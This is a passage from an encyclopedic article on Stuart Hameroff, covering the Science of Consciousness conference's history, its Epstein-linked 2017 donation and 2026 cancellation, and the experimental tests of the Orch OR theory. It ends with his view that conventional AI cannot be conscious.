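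Bartlett's article contains two complaints, one about the ideas on the program and one about who chose them. The usual defense, which answers only the first, is that nobody has an accepted explanation of consciousness, so an organizer who excludes every strange idea may exclude a correct one. Qualia Computing credits Hameroff with insisting that the conference discuss phenomena science hasn't explained. But a committee could have run an equally open program, so the defense doesn't justify giving one man, with a disputed theory of his own, so much control.

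Nixon defended the conference after attending the 2017 meeting in La Jolla, San Diego. He pointed out that parapsychology and psychedelics had been on the main stage in 1994, but in 2017 such subjects appeared only in smaller parallel sessions, if at all. He found most of the main sessions "scientific to the point of leaving me restless." In a workshop on machine consciousness, the artificial intelligence researcher Joscha Bach contradicted Penrose by arguing that minds are best understood as computational systems. This is good evidence that Hameroff gave his opponents a platform, though Nixon was judging a different year from Horgan and Johnson, and he admits some sympathy for woo.

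Nixon also noticed that people seldom argued. His examples were mechanistic theories of language and mind, which he disliked and expected the audience to challenge. A few questioners tried, but most people let the claims pass. By his account, the audience often didn't test what it heard, which makes an open program harder to defend.

Prominent researchers still attended. The University of Arizona's *TSC Conferences* archive lists a 2024 session on the thirty years since the first meeting, with Hameroff, Chalmers, Koch, the psychologist Susan Blackmore and the philosopher Paavo Pylkkänen.

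By 2026 Nixon's description no longer fitted. The University of Arizona's *TSC Plenary Program* for that April listed "Psi and Telepathy" as a main session, alongside others on the origin of life, lab-grown brain tissue and whether artificial intelligence can be conscious. The organizers had also taken a side. The university's *The Science of Consciousness* page divides the field into "neurocomputational" views, which treat the brain as a computer made of simple neurons, and "funda-mental" views, in which consciousness is built into the universe and reaches the brain through quantum biology. It presents TSC as exploring the funda-mental view, a pun Hameroff had used in the title of a 1998 paper. The conference can still invite its founder's critics, but promoting his position makes it harder to defend as a neutral forum for an unsettled field.

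### The move to the Arizona Astrobiology Center

In 2025, the University of Arizona honored Hameroff's work as an organizer by naming a professorship in consciousness studies after him and Thomas G. Bever, a linguist and former associate director of CCS. Eugene Jhong, a retired Google software developer who had met Hameroff at a TSC conference, committed $2 million to endow it. The university's *$2M gift establishes endowed chair to support consciousness studies* (2025) announced the Thomas G. Bever and Stuart R. Hameroff Chair on May 2, and Bever became its first holder. Jhong had already paid for an undergraduate minor in the subject, which began in 2023 and had 26 students two years later. The chair and the minor both belong to the College of Social and Behavioral Sciences.

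TSC left that college within months. In the program for the July 2025 meeting in Barcelona, which the Center for Consciousness Studies (2025) prepared in June, Hameroff still signed as the center's director. On September 2, the Arizona Astrobiology Center, another part of the university, announced the next conference, according to the University of Arizona's *The Science of Consciousness 2026* (2025). The move therefore happened that summer, about 21 years after Hameroff became director of CCS.

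According to an undated notice on the University of Arizona's *The Science of CONSCIOUSNESS Conference* page, the conference no longer had any connection with the college or with CCS, but Hameroff and his longtime assistant director, Abi Behar-Montefiore, would go on managing it. Dante Lauretta, the planetary scientist who directs the Astrobiology Center, would provide support and "future direction." The organizers' stated reason for the new home was that they thought the origins of life and of consciousness might be related. Hameroff was already working with Lauretta on material from an asteroid. The notice gives no reason for the separation of TSC and CCS.

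### The 2017 donation and the canceled conference

The 2017 meeting was originally planned for Shanghai. Hameroff told Nixon that the local organizers had wanted to rename it "The Technology and Science of Consciousness," and that he pulled out of what was "basically" a hostile takeover. He and Behar-Montefiore had only a month or two to reorganize the conference in La Jolla, where it opened on June 5.

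The La Jolla conference received $50,000 from Gratitude America, the foundation of the financier Jeffrey Epstein, who had pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting sex from a minor. The donation became widely known in July 2019, after Epstein's arrest on sex trafficking charges. Maxedon reported the university's response in *University Of Arizona Accepted Funds From Company Connected To Jeffrey Epstein*. Its spokesperson, Pam Scott, said that Epstein was not listed on the foundation's board at the time of the gift, that the university had been unaware of his involvement, and that it had no plans to return the money.

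On January 30, 2026, the US Department of Justice released a large collection of documents on Epstein, including emails about the gift. The Daily Wildcat, the university's student newspaper, reported that Hameroff and Epstein were in touch in March 2017 about the conference and had been in contact before then. Center staff and Epstein's accountant arranged for the money to go to the University of Arizona Foundation, which raises funds for the university.

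The university then corrected its 2019 account. Another spokesperson, Mitch Zak, said the university had recently learned that "certain university employees were then aware" of Epstein's association with Gratitude America. He said the leaders of the University of Arizona Foundation had not known of it, and that Epstein's foundation gave nothing further.

Hameroff apologized on X on February 3. He wrote that he deeply regretted interacting with Epstein in 2017, condemned Epstein's "awful activities" and called his own behavior shameful. He wrote of the gift, "He offered to help financially with a conference problem and I accepted. Nothing more." He did not say whether the problem was the late move from Shanghai. The university's statements and these news reports contain no accusation that Hameroff took part in Epstein's crimes.

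Herman (2026), a former vice president for research at the University of Minnesota, says in *How Jeffrey Epstein exploited colleges' 'tremendous drive to acquire money'* that universities generally screen donors but may skip a background check on a small gift, such as $5,000 for a conference. The gift to TSC was ten times as large.

On February 6, 2026, the university and the organizers canceled the conference planned for that April. The College Fix's *U. Arizona cancels major conference after speakers named in Epstein files* quotes the official announcement as saying it was "no longer feasible" to go ahead as planned. Hameroff wrote on X that the cancellation was necessary because the Epstein files mentioned several speakers and organizers, including himself. He apologized again, this time to Epstein's survivors, to people who had taken part in TSC and to his colleagues, especially those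 at the Astrobiology Center.

### San Diego and his present titles

New organizers rescheduled the conference for October 11–16, 2026, at a resort in San Diego. In July, Delorme (2026) announced in *Consciousness Takes Center Stage* that he and Thomas Brophy would chair it. Both work for the Institute of Noetic Sciences (IONS), Brophy as its president. The astronaut Edgar Mitchell founded IONS in 1973 to study consciousness and what it calls non-local phenomena, such as telepathy. Delorme is also known among neuroscientists for EEGLAB, a widely used program for analyzing EEG recordings. IONS was also a sponsor, and the University of Arizona's archive lists the University of California San Diego as host.

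The new leadership was unlikely to satisfy people who wanted less parapsychology. Brophy and Delorme had both been scheduled to take part in a workshop on telepathy, unidentified aerial phenomena and other "Poorly Understood Phenomena" at the canceled April meeting, according to the University of Arizona's *TSC 2026 Pre-Plenary Workshops* page.

Whether the San Diego meeting took place is unconfirmed. On November 22, more than five weeks after the meeting was due to end, the University of Arizona page still described it as upcoming. The page also included thanks to Hameroff, "who led this journey," but listed no role for him in San Diego, and Delorme did not mention him in the July announcement.

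Hameroff's current titles are also uncertain, because the University of Arizona has described him in several ways. On May 2, 2025, it listed him as an emeritus professor of anesthesiology and psychology and a research professor at the Arizona Space Institute. By November 3, the university's *From Inspiration to Endowment* (2025) described him as a research professor with the Astrobiology Center. The undated page about TSC's new home, still online in May 2026, lists him as a professor at that center, director of the conference, and retired from anesthesiology. But the page advertises the April meeting, so it probably predates the cancellation and can't show that he kept either post afterward. The emeritus titles are the most certain, because he has held them since 2003 and they don't depend on who runs the conference.

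## Later research, experimental tests and his view of conscious AI, 2006–2026

Hameroff's work as an anesthesiologist gave him a way to test Orch OR. If consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, as the theory holds, drugs that remove consciousness should disturb those processes. Much of his later research follows from this idea.

### The microtubule theory of anesthesia

In a 2006 article in the journal *Anesthesiology*, Hameroff started from the finding that anesthetics settle in oily pockets inside proteins. Many of these pockets contain aromatic rings of atoms, whose outer electrons spread over the whole ring and shift easily. A shift in one ring pushes on the electrons of the next, so the electrons in neighboring rings can oscillate together. He proposed that consciousness depends on these oscillations and that an anesthetic damps them by interacting with the electrons.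 Because the anesthetic forms no lasting chemical bond, the oscillations return when it leaves.

His 2015 paper with Travis Craddock, Jack Tuszynski and others located the effect in tubulin, which has 86 aromatic rings. In their computer models, the rings line up in paths through the protein, which the team called quantum channels, and anesthetics bind along these paths. In *Anesthetic Alterations of Collective Terahertz Oscillations in Tubulin Correlate with Clinical Potency* (2017), Craddock, Kurian and colleagues modeled eight anesthetics and found that the more potent ones disturbed tubulin's oscillations more. In *Quantum theories of consciousness* (2026), a critical review, Ma and Wang write that nobody has yet shown this correlation outside a computer model.

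The mainstream account is that anesthetics act mainly on receptors and ion channels in the neuron's outer membrane. Isoflurane, a common inhaled anesthetic, strengthens the GABA-A receptor, a channel that quiets a neuron when the chemical messenger GABA binds to it. *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* treats this as the drug's main mechanism. The best evidence for the receptor's role is that changing a single amino acid makes some GABA-A receptors insensitive to many anesthetics, and mice with this mutation are much less sensitive to the injected anesthetic etomidate. The evidence for isoflurane is less clear. Lor, Perouansky and Pearce (2020), in *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABAA Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated*, found that the same mutation only partly blocks isoflurane's effect on the receptor, and other experiments suggest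 that the drug has other targets too.

Supporters of Orch OR see room for their theory in the uncertainty about how anesthetics work. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* cites a 2008 paper by Edmond Eger and others, who concluded that no known receptor or combination of receptors could account for the effects of inhaled anesthetics. But Eger's paper was about why patients stop moving, which depends mostly on the spinal cord. Anesthetics may also cause unconsciousness in several ways, in which case there is no single target to find.

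### Ultrasound

Hameroff's ultrasound research grew out of work by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Tsukuba, Japan. The group reported that single microtubules conduct alternating current unusually well at certain frequencies, including some in the megahertz range (millions of cycles per second). Medical ultrasound vibrates at similar rates, so Hameroff wondered whether it might affect the brain by acting on microtubules.

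In 2013, Hameroff and his colleagues published a pilot trial of ultrasound in 31 patients with chronic pain. Each patient had one real and one sham treatment, and neither patients nor researchers knew which was which. The real treatment was 15 seconds of 8-megahertz ultrasound from an ordinary diagnostic scanner, at up to 152 milliwatts per square centimeter, applied over the frontal cortex on the side opposite the pain. According to *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound Neuromodulation*, mood was significantly better 10 and 40 minutes later. Pain also fell, but the change missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). One patient's headache briefly got worse.

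*Current state of clinical ultrasound neuromodulation* calls this the first report of its kind in humans. But *Using Low-Intensity Focused Ultrasound to Treat Depression and Anxiety Disorders* points out that the beam was unfocused, so nobody could tell which brain circuits it affected, and that the team did not measure brain function. The patients' mood may have improved simply because they were in less pain.

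In *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound to the Right Prefrontal Cortex Improves Mood* (2020), Sanguinetti, Hameroff and colleagues gave healthy volunteers 30 seconds of focused ultrasound at 0.5 megahertz. The volunteers' mood was better 20 and 30 minutes later, and the way their brain regions worked together had changed. According to *Low Intensity Focused Ultrasound for Non-invasive and Reversible Deep Brain Neuromodulation*, five 30-second sessions within a week reduced worry and improved positive mood compared with sham treatment in a double-blind pilot with 24 mildly to moderately depressed people. A more recent pilot had people with dementia or memory complaints use a device at home, but it had no control group, so it can't rule out a placebo effect.

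These trials suggest that ultrasound can change mood, but they don't test the microtubule idea. Ultrasound also opens pressure-sensitive channels in the neuron's membrane, which is enough to excite the cell. And mood improved at frequencies that differed by a factor of sixteen, which doesn't point to any particular microtubule resonance.

### What the 2014 review changed

Hameroff and Penrose gave Bandyopadhyay's resonances a larger role in *Consciousness in the universe* (2014), their main revision of Orch OR. They agreed with critics that flexing so many proteins would take too much energy and give off too much heat, and the revised theory no longer required tubulin to change shape. A tubulin's state now depended on the direction of its electric dipoles, or possibly on electron spin, a magnetic property.

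They also suggested a way to avoid the requirement that superpositions last 25 milliseconds. They proposed that microtubule vibrations at slightly different frequencies produce a slower beat, as two musical notes do when they are slightly out of tune. Vibrations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz differ by 40 cycles per second, the frequency of the brain rhythm they associate with consciousness. A superposition might then need to last only about 10⁻⁸ seconds. To get this result, they had to extend Penrose's rule so that a collapse leaves the system oscillating between two states instead of settling into one. They called the idea tentative.

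It also has a cost, because in Penrose's formula a faster collapse needs more mass. Going from 25 milliseconds to 10⁻⁸ seconds multiplies the number of tubulins by 2.5 million:

2 × 10¹⁰ × 2.5 × 10⁶ = 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulins.

The revision made the superposition much briefer but also far larger. If 0.1 percent of the tubulins in each neuron take part, as the review assumes for slower events, the superposition would involve 5 × 10¹⁰ neurons, more than half the brain. Hameroff and Penrose gave 10⁹ neurons, or one percent of the brain, but with 10¹⁸ tubulins, which by their own count is every tubulin in those neurons.

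They now considered the protective actin gel moot, because Bandyopadhyay seemed to have found coherence in warm microtubules without it. That reads a lot into his data, because sharp resonances also occur in a wine glass and are not by themselves evidence of superposition. They also cited reports of long-lived quantum coherence in photosynthesis as support, but in 2020 Jianshu Cao and others concluded that the relevant coherence there is too brief to matter for energy transfer.

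The review also went through twenty predictions that Hameroff had published in 1998, and concluded that the theory had "fared rather well so far." Several were still untested. One prediction was that the microtubules in dendrites mostly have the A-lattice, an arrangement of tubulins without a seam, which Hameroff and Penrose think is best for quantum computing. Microtubules from mouse brains turned out to have mainly the B-lattice. Hameroff and Penrose replied that A-lattice patches might be rare or temporary and still be enough, which makes the prediction much harder to refute.

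### The search for radiation from collapse

One experiment tested the physics of collapse without biological material. In Lajos Diósi's version of gravity-related collapse, a faint random noise constantly jostles every particle, which makes charged particles give off radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where 1,400 meters of rock block most cosmic rays. Their detector, described in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021), was a 375-cubic-centimeter germanium crystal inside copper and lead shielding.

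The predicted radiation depends on R₀, the distance over which the theory smears out a particle's mass. A smaller R₀ means faster collapse and more radiation. In about 62 days the team recorded 576 events in the relevant energy range, compared with 506 expected from known sources, and found no convincing sign of collapse. They concluded that R₀ must be larger than 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters. The natural choice for R₀, the spread of a nucleus in the crystal, is about a tenth of that, so they ruled it out.

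In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi, Catalina Curceanu and others applied the limit to Orch OR. With that limit, a collapse within 25 milliseconds requires about 10²³ tubulins if each nucleus in a tubulin moves by about its own width, according to Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022). The whole brain has about 10²⁰. Moving entire tubulins by about 3 nanometers would reduce the requirement to 10¹², but such large superpositions are far harder to protect. The group called Orch OR "highly implausible" when combined with this simplest model of collapse.

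In *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (2023), the philosopher Kelvin McQueen accepted the calculation but denied that it refuted Hameroff and Penrose, because they had never adopted Diósi's model. Penrose thinks collapse is instantaneous and works backward in time, so the particle was always roughly where it ends up. On this view, it gets no sudden push and gives off no telltale radiation. Penrose has not supplied equations for this process.

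The experimenters now agree that their experiment did not test Penrose's formula for the lifetime of a superposition (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, 2026). The XENONnT dark-matter detector has since raised the lower limit on R₀ about eightfold, but that limit also applies only to Diósi's type of noise. These experiments do not constrain Orch OR, because Penrose has not said how a collapse unfolds. A direct test would put a tiny mirror in superposition and measure how long the superposition lasts, but nobody can yet isolate a mirror well enough. A positive result would support only the physics of Orch OR, not its claims about microtubules and consciousness.

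### Light energy in microtubules

Hameroff's *Research Overview* describes a two-part test of Orch OR, for which the Templeton World Charity Foundation gave $230,000 over two years. The researchers would first look for quantum optical effects in microtubules and then see whether anesthetics dampen them. Hameroff wrote that failure at either step would in effect falsify the theory.

At Princeton, Aarat Kalra, Greg Scholes and colleagues used ultraviolet light to excite tryptophan, one of tubulin's aromatic amino acids, and measured how far the energy traveled. Hameroff co-authored their 2023 paper. The energy moved about 6.6 nanometers, farther than simple hopping from ring to ring would easily explain. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives distances of 5.6 nanometers with the anesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with the anesthetic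 isoflurane, a drop of 12 to 15 percent.

The test came out as Hameroff had predicted, but Orch OR needs much more. The energy traveled less than the length of a single tubulin, about 8 nanometers, whereas the theory requires a superposition across many neurons. The Princeton team thought the anesthetics might simply change how electric forces act between the tryptophans. A drug that settles among a protein's aromatic rings could well do this whether or not the protein has any role in consciousness.

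A second experiment, in Aristide Dogariu's laboratory at the University of Central Florida, shone pulses of blue light on tubulin and microtubules. By Hameroff's account, tubulin took hundreds of milliseconds to re-emit half the light, and microtubules took more than a second. The anesthetics etomidate and isoflurane shortened the delay, while a related drug that isn't an anesthetic did not. He attributes the delay to superradiance, in which many molecules emit light together. But superradiance normally speeds up emission, so it doesn't explain a delay by itself.

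In 2024, Babcock and colleagues reported superradiance in large networks of tryptophan, including microtubules. It is not yet known whether anesthetics suppress it in proportion to their strength, and *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes an experiment to find out. All this research concerns the optics of microtubules outside a living brain. New Scientist (2024) called the evidence that fragile quantum states can last in the brain "tentative," but even that seems too strong a description of results from purified protein.

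### Anesthesia in rats

If anesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilizes microtubules might make animals harder to anesthetize. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this at Wellesley College with eight male rats. They exposed each rat to 4 percent isoflurane and timed how long it took to stop righting itself when turned on its back, a standard proxy for losing consciousness. After an injection of epothilone B, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average, and seven of the eight took longer. The researchers timing the rats didn't know which drug each had received.

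The study's weakness is that every rat had its control sessions first, so the delay could partly reflect growing tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance might add up to 40 seconds, though their data were also consistent with no tolerance, and argued that it couldn't explain the full 69-second delay. But when they left out eight outlying readings, the 95 percent confidence interval for the delay was 13 to 43 seconds, so 40 seconds of tolerance could explain all or nearly all of it. Four other rats that never received epothilone B also took 69 seconds longer after about ten weeks of repeated anesthesia. A group given only dummy injections on the same schedule would have shown how much of the delay came from tolerance.

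In 2025, Li and colleagues reported that several microtubule drugs changed how sensitive mice were to isoflurane, a result that Ma and Wang describe as broadly a replication. An earlier study of breast cancer surgery found that patients who had taken taxanes, another class of microtubule stabilizer, needed more opioid painkillers but not significantly more anesthetic.

Together these results make it plausible that microtubules affect how anesthetics work, but they don't show that quantum effects are involved. A drug could change how neurons respond to isoflurane by altering the transport of supplies along microtubules, without any quantum effect. Khan and colleagues concede that their finding is compatible with conventional theories of consciousness, although they think it fits Orch OR better. Ma and Wang want larger studies in independent laboratories, with the analysis fixed in advance.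 They conclude that no quantum theory of consciousness yet convincingly meets their standards for physical feasibility, testability and explaining experience.

### Bennu and the origin of life

Hameroff also extended the theory to the time before brains existed. He planned to work with Dante Lauretta, who led OSIRIS-REx, the NASA mission that brought a sample of the asteroid Bennu to Earth in 2023. The sample contains carbon compounds older than life on Earth. Hameroff was interested in those with aromatic rings like the ones in tubulin, and planned to study such molecules with Lauretta using the same kinds of optical tests. Eugene Jhong, who also endowed the consciousness chair at Arizona, gave Lauretta's center $1 million for research on the origins of life and consciousness.

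In May 2024, Hameroff gave a talk titled "Consciousness Pre-Dates Life." A University of Arizona page advertising the talk cites a recent NASA experiment as evidence for the claim. If every objective reduction involves a brief moment of experience, as Orch OR assumes, such moments occurred long before cells existed. Rings clustered in oily droplets could have protected larger superpositions, and he suggests that such experience may have prompted the origin of life and driven its evolution.

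The Bennu sample can show that the ingredients were available, but not that they felt anything. If compounds from the asteroid respond to anesthetics as microtubules do, someone who already accepts Orch OR could take this as a sign of primitive experience in the early solar system. Anyone else would have reason to think that the response is ordinary chemistry that also occurs in lifeless material, and is therefore a poor marker of consciousness.

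### Conscious AI

Hameroff thinks that ordinary computation doesn't produce consciousness, however capable the program. In his *Research Overview*, he describes consciousness as "more like music than computation." He allows that a quantum computer modeled on biology might be conscious. In 2014 he and Penrose speculated about conscious creatures living on neutron stars.

Hameroff's position on conscious AI depends on two premises of Orch OR, that objective reduction is real and that experience accompanies it. If both are true, a conscious machine would have to keep enough mass in an organized superposition until the superposition collapsed by itself, which ordinary chips don't do. The claim that AI can't truly understand also depends on Penrose's argument that understanding is non-computable.

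Functionalists reply that the right organization is enough for consciousness in any material. Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would go on behaving normally and reporting the same experiences, so it seems implausible that those experiences would fade without the person noticing. Hameroff can answer that no ordinary chip could do the same job if neurons rely on non-computable collapses, but then he has to show that neurons do rely on them.

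The neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block also doubted in 2026 that silicon AI would be conscious, but for reasons that don't involve quantum collapse. Seth connects consciousness with being alive, and Block thinks it may depend on the biological machinery that carries out the brain's computations. Tononi thinks it depends on a physical pattern of cause and effect that conventional computers lack, whatever program they run.
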